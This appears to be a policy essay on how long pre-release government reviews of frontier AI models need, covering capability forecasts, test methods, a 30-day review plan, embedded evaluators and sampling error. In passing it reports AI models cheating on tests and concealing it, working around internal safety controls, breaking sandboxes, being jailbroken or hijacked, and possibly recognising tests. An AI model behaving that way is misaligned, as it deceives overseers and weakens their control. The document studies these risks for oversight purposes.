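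Forecasters also struggle to know which trend to extend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested each curve on later data. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves predicted the later data about equally well, so Epoch couldn't settle on one growth rate. The three measures mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train a model on millions of attempts.

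A computer can usually check whether a hacking attack worked, but testing a biological procedure takes a laboratory, so a reviewer should be wary of using one general trend to predict both abilities. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, reports that the British government cut its estimate of the doubling time for hacking ability from eight months to four. That revision raises the expected growth over a year from just under threefold to eightfold.

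### How accurate have the forecasts been?

Two sets of forecasts published in early 2025 can now be checked against the same results. Pimpale and colleagues extrapolated trends to January 2026, and 421 people answered a survey about the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared the median survey answers with what happened.

| Benchmark | Trend forecast | Survey median | Best score at the end of 2025 |
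|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research; human expert = 1) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The trend forecast for RE-Bench assumed little elicitation, which partly explains why it was so low. Both groups' forecasts were slightly too high on software and 16 to 20 points too low on hacking, the only one of the three benchmarks that directly measures a dangerous ability. Some survey respondents had expected companies to be reluctant to report high hacking scores.

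Pimpale and colleagues also expected Cybench scores to reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved nearly every Cybench task. The researchers expected a model to match the expert score on RE-Bench around December 2026 too, but one did so a year earlier. That was within their interval, which ran from August 2025 to May 2033 and was too wide to be useful for planning.

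Longer-range forecasts were less accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. In August 2025 he had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025. He was more optimistic than most forecasters on both benchmarks.

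Todd found that superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He attributes part of his own error to treating a rise in score from 2% to 4% as a small step, when on the usual S-shaped curve it is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. That mistake is easy to make with dangerous capabilities, because lawmakers want the warning while scores are still low.

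### Mythos arrives early

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, which mostly measures how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

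A reviewer following the trend would therefore have expected a model this good at exploiting flaws to arrive around November, but it arrived in April. That seven-month gap is far longer than any review period proposed in Congress or by the White House, so a reviewer who relied on the trend to decide when to build harder tests couldn't have caught up during the review.

Epoch couldn't make the same comparison for finding new flaws, because no public benchmark of that skill was hard enough for the best models. Without measurements of a skill, no one can forecast it. Companies that used Mythos Preview reported far more flaws than before, but they had also spent much more on looking for them.

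Testing an unfinished model can also mislead. In the public results, an early version of Mythos Preview from partway through development was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, and the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much better. A reviewer who tested the early version and assumed the finished model would be similar would have missed most of the improvement.

The trend may also be changing faster than outsiders can see. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic based on 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews with staff. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or three times. A combined benchmark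 score grew 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Six months of work produces about eight months' worth of progress at 1.3 times the old rate, a year's worth at twice the rate, and 18 months' worth at three times the rate. A reviewer preparing for an Anthropic model six months away would have to allow for that whole range, and also for the possibility that the model might be another exception like Mythos.

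The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration in Anthropic's AI development. METR attributed most of the current speed-up to AI helping with the research, which forecasts based on compute would miss. Forecasts based on public models might miss it too, because the evidence included several models that Anthropic hadn't released. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so a regulator relying on published material would have worse data for forecasting than the company has.

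### From a score to harm

Even a perfect forecast of benchmark scores would leave the hardest step. To find out whether a model helps people do something dangerous, researchers can give some volunteers the model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how well they do. The difference is called uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that such studies can take months, and proposes predicting the uplift from a new model using studies of older ones:

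predicted uplift = β1 × benchmark 1 + β2 × benchmark 2 + … + βn × benchmark n

Each β is estimated from earlier models and measures how much uplift tends to change when that benchmark score changes. The benchmarks that predict help with biological weapons may differ from those that predict help with hacking, so each danger needs its own formula.

The argument for predicting study results from benchmark scores is that a full study with volunteers for every new version of a model would often finish after the next version was released. But each full study adds only one or a few models to the data. With six studied models and five benchmarks, the formula could fit past results almost perfectly and still predict the next model's badly. It would also be least reliable for a model that scored higher than any already studied, as most new frontier models do.

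Experts have found this step hard too. In the 2025 survey, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers from medium to high that year, and OpenAI did raise it. Many had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people without expertise, though the same group had predicted the year's FrontierMath score to within a percentage point.

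### What the law can use a forecast for

These methods are good enough for reviewers to plan which specialists to recruit, how long the test tasks should be and which upcoming models to look at first. If a forecast is too high, reviewers waste some preparation. Recent forecasts of dangerous abilities have more often been too low, so reviewers should prepare tests hard enough for a model about a year ahead of the trend. That is close to the upper end of Epoch's range for Mythos Preview.

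A forecast can't justify clearing a model for release, because clearance means ruling out a dangerous ability and past forecasts have been too inaccurate for that. They have been off by 20 points on hacking within a year, and a ceiling on mathematics performance went from 3% to 94%. A developer could also choose the method, benchmark or level of elicitation that gave the lowest prediction. The case for relying on forecasts is strongest for minor updates, because the new model is close to ones that researchers have already studied. Even then, a short test of the finished model would be safer and would probably take only a few days.

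If the European Commission grants a developer an exception based on forecasts, the exception should lapse unless the developer sends measured results for the finished model before release.

Regulators could also improve the forecasts. Developers already make them. Anthropic, for example, gave METR its predictions for a future model. A law could require a developer to send its forecasts with the first notice, update them at set points in training and report the measured scores at release. For the company in the example, the regulator would have predictions from day −16 and results by day 240. After a few models, the regulator would know how far to trust that company's predictions and in which direction they tended to be wrong.

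## Choosing tests that fit the time available

Forecasts help a reviewer prepare, but someone still has to test the finished model. Testing methods take from a few hours to most of a year, and the slower methods come closer to measuring harm. A reviewer with little time will therefore learn a lot about the model's knowledge but much less about what people could do with the model.

Evaluators rarely publish how many people worked on a test, so the staff numbers below are rough estimates, as are some of the durations. These figures assume the tests already exist.

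| Method | Time | Staff | What it can establish | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated question sets | Hours to two days | One or two engineers | What the model knows, compared with experts | Whether a person could act on the answers |
| Long agent tasks, such as simulated cyberattacks | Several days to three weeks | Three to five engineers and security specialists | What the model can do by itself | Real targets with active defenders |
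| Expert red-teaming | One week to two months | At least three specialists for each danger | Unexpected abilities and failures | Anything the experts didn't think to try |
| Safeguard tests | Two to five weeks | Four to ten attackers, plus the developer's engineers | How hard it is to get dangerous help from the product | Attacks that nobody has found yet |
| Controlled trials with volunteers | About two months in a laboratory, plus preparation and analysis | A laboratory team and 150 or more volunteers | Whether people do better with the model's help | Models newer than those in the trial |

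### Question sets and long tasks

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers every method in the table except the last. One of its biology tests has 350 questions about virology experiments that went wrong. Each question lists several statements, and the model gets credit only for picking exactly the true ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model at the time, scored 55.5%, while 36 human virologists averaged 22.1%. On another set, with 108 questions about errors in published laboratory protocols, Sol scored 43.5%, below the 54% that OpenAI uses as its mark for a strong expert.

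Both sets test whether a model can fix a failed experiment, yet Sol does much better than an expert on one and somewhat worse on the other. A reviewer should therefore run several sets, which takes only a few more hours. Writing them takes much longer, and nobody could produce a set like OpenAI's third in the first week of a review. For that set, OpenAI had scientists write up 52 procedures from their own laboratory work and add three questions to each, and then had 12 other experts take the test.

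In a long agent task, the model gets a goal and tools and works by itself for hours or days. Computers can run many of these tasks at once. ExploitGym, for example, has 869 challenges in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. At six hours each, running them one after another would take 5,214 hours, but 100 machines could finish them in just over two days.

Harder tasks reveal more about a model's abilities. Sol completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. Sol never completed a second simulated attack, on a network with antivirus software on every machine, though it reached step 21 of 23 three times. The institute cautioned that real company networks are larger and more complicated. Testers can reduce this gap between simulations and real networks by using real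 products as targets. Sol solved 19 of the 197 challenges that the security firm Irregular set against current software and hardware.

Interpreting the scores can take longer than running the tests. METR (2026) couldn't get a robust measurement of Sol's time horizon because the model cheated so often. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR still judged that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had supplied. An outside reviewer whose own test fails near the deadline may have little other evidence to use.

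### Experts and safeguards

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to make a model do something harmful, using whatever approach they like. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an exercise from July 2025. A CAISI team got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. The team found two security flaws but at first thought that attackers couldn't use them. After further analysis, it combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent and could take over a user's session about half the time. If the team had run out of time before that analysis, it might have reported the flaws as harmless.

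Safeguard tests are similar, but testers attack the version that the public will get. Four private firms began testing GPT-5.6's safeguards on June 3, 2026, 36 days before OpenAI published the system card. They could read the reasoning of the AI monitor that screens conversations, which real attackers can't do. The AI Security Institute had similar access. In every round, it found universal jailbreaks for hacking (ways around the safeguards that work on many different requests), often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix each one, but the institute expected to find more.

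OpenAI also used over 700,000 chip-hours to search for jailbreaks automatically, equivalent to running about 970 chips for 30 days. The best attack it found succeeded 10% of the time at first and never after repairs, but that result applies only to that attack.

Even a short safeguard test is worth running because it can find serious problems quickly. If an expert gets past the safeguards in an afternoon, the safeguards are clearly weak, though a week of failed attempts is much less convincing evidence that they are strong. Most of the weeks spent on safeguard testing go to repairing the safeguards and attacking them again.

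### A laboratory trial with novices

The most direct ethical way to measure uplift for biological weapons is a trial in which beginners attempt similar but harmless laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial so far. It ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, with 153 volunteers from the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

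The researchers randomly assigned 77 volunteers to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where staff taught them safety but no biology. The volunteers had five tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

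Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%) and took about six days less to do it. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

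The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard approximation, an 80% chance would have required 600 to 700 volunteers. The laboratory also supplied the materials and equipment, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

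The 39 sessions took 58 days, almost twice as long as a 30-day review, which would have had room for 20 to 22 of them. The paper came out 180 days after the last session. By then, Anthropic had released three successive replacements for Claude Opus 4, the model the volunteers started with. The trial also needed ethics approval, an advisory board, an independent statistician and a committee to check attendance, and most of these had to be in place before the first session.

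Trials on a computer need no laboratory, so they are easier to fit into a review. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology tests from about 5% to over 17%, and on one set of virology questions from 5% to 28%. This result doesn't contradict the laboratory trial, which measured something different. But a reviewer who had only the computer result would probably overestimate how much the model helps in a laboratory.

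### How long evaluators have really had

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the testing times that developers and evaluators have published. The author compiled the list with AI help and spot-checked it. Many developers don't disclose these times, so the list may not be typical of the industry.

| Evaluator | Model | Release | Time for access or testing |
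|---|---|---|---|
| METR | o1-preview | September 2024 | 6 days |
| METR | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About a week |
| METR | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days |
| METR | o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 15 days to three weeks |
| METR | GPT-5 | August 2025 | Three weeks |
| METR | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Two weeks |
| Apollo Research | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Less than a week |
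| Apollo Research | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | At most 12 days |
| AI Security Institute | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Less than a week |
| AI Security Institute | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 8 days |
| AI Security Institute | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 working days |
| CAISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | One week |
| CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | One week |

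None of these evaluators had 30 days. METR came closest with GPT-5, which it first received 28 days before release. The AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluators, suggests at least 20 working days for substantially new systems, the same figure as in the EU's Code of Practice.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or secretly work against their developers, received one version of Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and another two days later. The model was released on February 5. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. This is the only refusal in Apollo's *Scheming research*, which lists 16 assessments since 2024. Apollo was probably right to decline. A law should let reviewers report that they had too little time, or some will feel obliged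 to reach a verdict from whatever tests they managed to run.

### A 30-day plan

The plan below is for a substantially new model that might be dangerous in both hacking and biology. It assumes that the tests are ready and that the reviewer has about 13 people: a leader, two engineers, four security specialists, three biologists and three people to attack the safeguards. Day 1 is a Monday.

| Day | Work |
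|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the finished model without its safeguards and record the exact version |
| 2 | Connect the tools and check that the test environment is sealed off |
| 3 | Run a few tests on an older model to confirm that they still give the expected results |
| 4–5 | Quick screen: run all the question sets and short hacking exercises |
| 6–7 | Run longer agent tasks over the weekend, with someone on call |
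| 8 | Compare the results with earlier models and choose what to study closely |
| 9–12 | Focused tests: start the simulated attacks and the biologists' red-teaming |
| 13–14 | Repeat the most informative tasks with larger computing budgets |
| 15–19 | Finish the focused tests; begin attacking the public version's safeguards |
| 20–22 | The developer repairs the safeguards while reviewers read the records of the focused tests |
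| 23–24 | Retry the successful attacks and look for new ones |
| 25–26 | Write the report, including what the reviewers couldn't test |
| 27–28 | Keep the weekend free for repeating doubtful tests |
| 29 | The developer checks facts and marks confidential material |
| 30 | Deliver the report |

The check on day 2 is essential because tests themselves caused intrusions into outside systems in July 2026.

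The decision on day 8 saves the most work. If the new model is no better than one that has already had a full assessment, the reviewers can skip the focused tests and go straight to the safeguards. If it is far better at hacking but not at biology, they can move people from biology to hacking.

The developer doesn't need to finish its safeguards until day 15, so it can finish them about two weeks before launch and still give reviewers a full 30 days. But the underlying model has to be final on day 1. If the developer replaces it on day 12, the reviewers have to repeat at least the quick screen, and they may not have time for the remaining tests.

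The plan's weakest part is the two days it allows for the second round of safeguard tests. Going by the AI Security Institute's experience, that may be enough time to find a new jailbreak, but it is too short to conclude much if testers don't find one.

### Fourteen days or ninety

A 14-day review has only ten working days. Setup takes two, the quick screen three and the report two, which leaves three days for both the focused tests and the safeguard tests. The longer plan has nine days for the focused tests alone. In a 14-day review, the reviewers would have to focus on one danger and attack the safeguards once.

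| Question | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model know more than earlier ones? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can it complete a long simulated attack? | Only if hacking is the one danger chosen | Yes | Yes, including on a network with defenders |
| Can experts get past the safeguards? | One round of attacks | Two rounds | Many rounds |
| Do the repairs work? | No time to check | Brief check | Thorough check |
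| Do novices do better on computer tests? | No | No | Yes, with volunteers ready |
| Do novices do better in a laboratory? | No | No | Only with a trial ready to start, and small effects could go unnoticed |

Two weeks can be enough to review a small update. METR spent that long on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and concluded that it was a low-risk, incremental improvement on a model METR already knew. But a 14-day review leaves little time to develop new experiments, which Apollo needed to assess Opus 4.6. A law that gave every model 14 days would therefore work best for small updates, which need review the least.

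With ninety days, reviewers could build tests for whatever surprised them in the quick screen. They could add human defenders to a simulated network, or put the safeguards through a month of attacks and repairs. Even then, a laboratory trial as long as Hong and colleagues' would leave only 32 days for everything else, including the analysis. Running such trials all year on the best models available, and using the results in every review, would be more sensible. The results would always be somewhat out of date, but no review period under discussion is long enough to produce new ones.

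### Testing before training ends

Reviewers can also gain time by starting before the model is finished. During training, developers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints. OpenAI has let outsiders test early checkpoints since GPT-4. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to 9, 2026, two weeks before the model's release.

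If the reviewers in the plan received a checkpoint a month early, they could connect their tools, repair broken tests and decide provisionally which dangers to study. When the finished model arrived, they could confirm the setup on day 1 and start the focused tests on day 2, alongside the quick screen. That would give them 14 working days for focused tests instead of nine, without delaying the release.

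Reviewers can't clear the finished model on a checkpoint's results, because later training may change the model a great deal, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview. They would still have to rerun the quick screen and repeat any focused test where the new scores differed noticeably. Even so, reviewers would probably learn more under a law that gave them a checkpoint a month early and then 30 days with the finished model than under one that gave them 45 days with the finished model and no earlier access.

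### Evaluators inside the company

Testing a finished model can't settle questions about how its developer trained it. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated and concealed it. If a later model appeared to do this less, it might be better behaved, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR considers it impossible to tell which from ordinary tests before release, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

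Anthropic and OpenAI both announced arrangements of this kind in late 2026. On October 15, Anthropic said it had given six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without the company's approval, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR may say so publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive. The evaluators generally can't see customer data, privileged legal communications or details of the models' architecture.

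On November 16, OpenAI announced its own programme with four outside groups. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at the company investigating whether models try to undermine the methods for keeping them under control. The team will look at training, evaluations and use inside the company. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will help monitor training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception.

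OpenAI's terms are narrower than Anthropic's. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to.

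Time matters as well as these limits. Four months is about ten times the longest period Apollo could have had with Opus 4.6. Three outside researchers who investigated a July security breach involving OpenAI's agents had six days on site. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers.

Embedded evaluators could do much of the preparation for a legally required review. They would already know the company's systems, have read its incident reports and followed the model through training. An official reviewer could then spend the 30 days checking their findings on the finished model. Neither company promises this in its announcement, because the arrangements aren't tied to particular releases. Mowshowitz also points out that none of OpenAI's four projects checks whether the company keeps its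 own safety commitments, which is the main thing the American state laws require of it.

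## How far a test result can be wrong

A 30-day review produces scores, such as the share of dangerous requests the model refused or the number of simulated attacks it completed. A longer review would make some scores more accurate, because reviewers could ask more questions and discover more of what the model can do. Extra time would do little to fix a test that measures the wrong thing, and it might not help at all if the model can detect that it is being tested.

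### Sampling error

A test uses a few hundred questions to represent the millions that users might ask, so every score is partly luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to calculate the typical size of this error, which statisticians call the standard error. For a pass rate p on n unrelated questions, it is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

In about 95% of samples, the measured rate is within 1.96 standard errors of the true one.

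Chinese providers have to show that their models refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 questions. At that rate, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 300), or about 1.3 percentage points, so a model that refuses 285 questions could have a true refusal rate from about 92.5% to 97.5%.

A model with a true refusal rate of 93% would pass about one time in ten. If its developer could keep retesting it on fresh samples, it would probably pass within seven tries, so a law with a pass mark should make developers report every attempt. Lawmakers could also set the mark above the rate they want. To be 95% sure that the true rate is at least 95%, a reviewer would need to see 292 refusals out of 300.

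Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, and reviewers would have to write most of the extra ones beforehand. Near-copies of existing questions don't help much. If the 300 questions were 30 requests worded ten ways each, and the model treated every wording of a request alike, the standard error would be about 4 points. Miller found the same problem in a real reading test with many questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was three times what the simple formula gave.

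A small gap between two models' scores may be due to chance. If two models each score about 80% on the same 300 questions, the gap between them has to exceed about 6.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If the reviewer compares the models question by question, and their results are moderately correlated, a gap of 4.5 points is enough. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant. The EU's Code of Practice lets a company skip outside evaluation if its new model scores no higher than an older, safe one, apart from negligible differences. A company that uses this exemption should have to supply the question-by-question results, so that someone can check whether the difference is negligible or the test was too small to detect a larger one.

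Sampling error is largest for long agent tasks, because each attempt is expensive and testers can run only a few. When the British AI Security Institute (AISI) first tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model completed a simulated attack in three of ten attempts. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Running more attempts for a few days would narrow that range considerably.

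### When a test finds no failures

If a model passes every trial, the formula above gives a standard error of zero, which is wrong. Under the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n after n trials with no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that the model passes all n trials is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p = 3/n and lower when p is higher.

With 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the share of dangerous requests the model would answer is 1%. If people sent the released model a million such requests, it could answer as many as 10,000 of them. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean trials.

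Some of the behaviour that worries developers is at least that rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model worked around safety controls inside the company in fewer than 0.01% of the responses that Anthropic monitored. At a rate of 0.01%, a test with 300 trials would have a 3% chance of catching even one case. An outside reviewer with a few hundred test cases would therefore probably miss behaviour that developers can find by monitoring heavy internal use.

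The rule also assumes that the trials are a random sample of what the model will face, but attackers don't choose their requests at random. After 300 failed attacks based on the same few ideas, a reviewer still doesn't know how the model would respond to a new idea, and 3,000 more attempts of the same kind wouldn't help.

### The elicitation gap

A low score may mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers didn't bring it out. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows and what the model could do with better elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities describes only a testing configuration if it leaves out the elicitation method.

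Testers can narrow the gap by writing better prompts, for instance by including worked examples. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure after reading eight scored reports from an earlier model's attempts. Testers can also give a model better tools, organised by a program called a scaffold that passes results back to the model and keeps it working. Better scaffolding and tools nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on software problems.

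Refusals hide what a model can do, but fine-tuning (further training) can stop it from refusing. Anthropic found that refusals lowered Mythos 5.1's scores on several biology tests, so it took some of the results from a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, though even that version occasionally refused.

The last method is to let the model work for longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with token budgets ten to 1,000 times larger than usual. The study allowed five million tokens per attempt on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, compared with a typical limit of 64,000. It also let models revise their answers, and in some runs told them whether an answer was right.

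Scores rose substantially on hacking, hard mathematics and expert knowledge, and less on some other benchmarks. Newer models scored higher with large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. Tests with a fixed budget can therefore understate the abilities of each new generation more than those of the last. A reviewer who kept the same budget every year for consistency could miss much of the progress.

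McFadyen and colleagues used simple methods and did not tune them to each benchmark, so their results are still a lower bound. They recommend reporting a model's score at a range of budgets. This is good advice for a legally required review, because a score that is still rising at the largest budget is a sign that the test stopped too early. Scores at small budgets also indicate what an attacker with little money could do.

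Elicitation is one of the best uses of extra days. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models, which would occupy both engineers in the 30-day plan for at least a week. The same paper describes a study with 62,808 test runs on six frontier models, in which the choice of scaffold had little effect on safety scores as long as the test format stayed the same. Reviewers short of time should therefore work on eliciting dangerous abilities before they try several scaffolds on safety questions.

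Reading academic studies can't make up for lost time either. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites an audit of 4,766 papers, in which the median paper tested models 10.85 points behind the frontier at the time on Epoch AI's capabilities index. This figure measures how far the published literature lags behind the frontier, not how much anyone underestimated a particular model.

### Cheating and leaked answers

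Some errors make a model look more capable than it is. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models broke the rules in AISI's hacking tests, at rates from 7.8% of runs (Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4). AISI considers these rates lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. If all of GPT-5.4's attempts to cheat had worked and the testers had counted them as successes, its score would have been 14 percentage points too high.

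Asking the model isn't enough, because the models in AISI's experiments didn't reliably admit what they had done. Someone has to go through the records and decide which successes count. This is slow, and more days would help, provided the developer lets reviewers see the model's reasoning as well as its answers.

A model can also score too high because its training data included the questions. More testing with the same questions would only make the wrong score look more precise. The usual remedy is to keep the test secret. For two of its biology tests, Anthropic used unpublished data from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, so it has high confidence that Mythos 5.1 had not seen the answers. A government reviewer could do the same, but it would need to prepare the data before the review and keep it out of later training sets.

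### Tests that measure the wrong thing

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so highly that their scores no longer show which is better. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of an earlier pair of Anthropic models, reports that they scored 94% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and that Anthropic considered the benchmark saturated. Anthropic has also stopped running its automated tests of AI research ability on new models, because recent models had beaten the highest human scores on many of those tests.

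An alarming result can be hard to interpret when a test is saturated. On a test of the ability to run online influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and its targets were simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but they applied before the model took the test. A developer that can call a test inconclusive after seeing the score has too much freedom, so the law should require it to state in advance which tests it considers valid and what result would change its mind.

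Small changes to a test can also change its results. Anthropic updated the software for a virology test so that newer models could use more of their reasoning. Claude Opus 5's score then fell from 0.59 to 0.55, while Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Sampling error could explain shifts this small. Whatever the cause, this test is not a sound basis for clearing one of these models and holding back the other.

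A mismatch between test scores and real harm is harder to fix. Anthropic plans to drop one of its automated biology tests because the grading can reject approaches that might work and accept designs that wouldn't. More attempts at the test wouldn't help, because the grading criteria are at fault.

Human judges avoid some of these problems but disagree with one another. When chemistry experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped them on a scale from 0 to 4, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. A review with only one of these experts could have reached either conclusion. Recruiting more experts would reduce this error, but it wouldn't show how their ratings relate to the chance of an attack.

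Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic's biology scores keep rising but no one has said what score would cross the company's next danger threshold. He agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 doesn't cross it, but doubts that this method would catch the model that does. His complaint seems fair, because researchers would need many more controlled trials, on several generations of models, to know what a given score implies about harm. They couldn't get that evidence by reviewing one model for longer.

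### Testing a different version

Reviewers sometimes test a different version of a model from the one that is released. For Mythos 5.1, the outside experts and volunteers mostly used an earlier helpful-only version, which Anthropic calls representative. Anthropic suspects that some of the weaknesses they found were worse in that version than in the final one, which modestly lowered its confidence in its conclusions. The tested version can also be more capable than the released one. Mowshowitz reports that METR received an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

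Two versions of a model can have the same name. In May 2026, about a month after its first results on Mythos Preview, AISI reported on a newer version. *Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, up from three. With so few attempts, that improvement could be luck. But the newer version also completed a second simulated attack three times in ten, which no model had done before.

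Safeguards also change between model versions. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than those for Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust, but a reviewer who had tested only the old ones couldn't confirm that.

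A longer review won't fix a mismatch between the tested and released versions, and it may make one more likely, since developers keep working on the model in the meantime. A law should therefore require developers to disclose any later change to the model or its safeguards, so that reviewers can repeat the most important tests.

Even established evaluators are not guaranteed access. In September 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests for the first time. AISI was among the outside testers again for Mythos 5.2. A law that sets the number of days for testing but lets the developer decide who gets access would not have prevented AISI's exclusion.

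### Models that recognise a test

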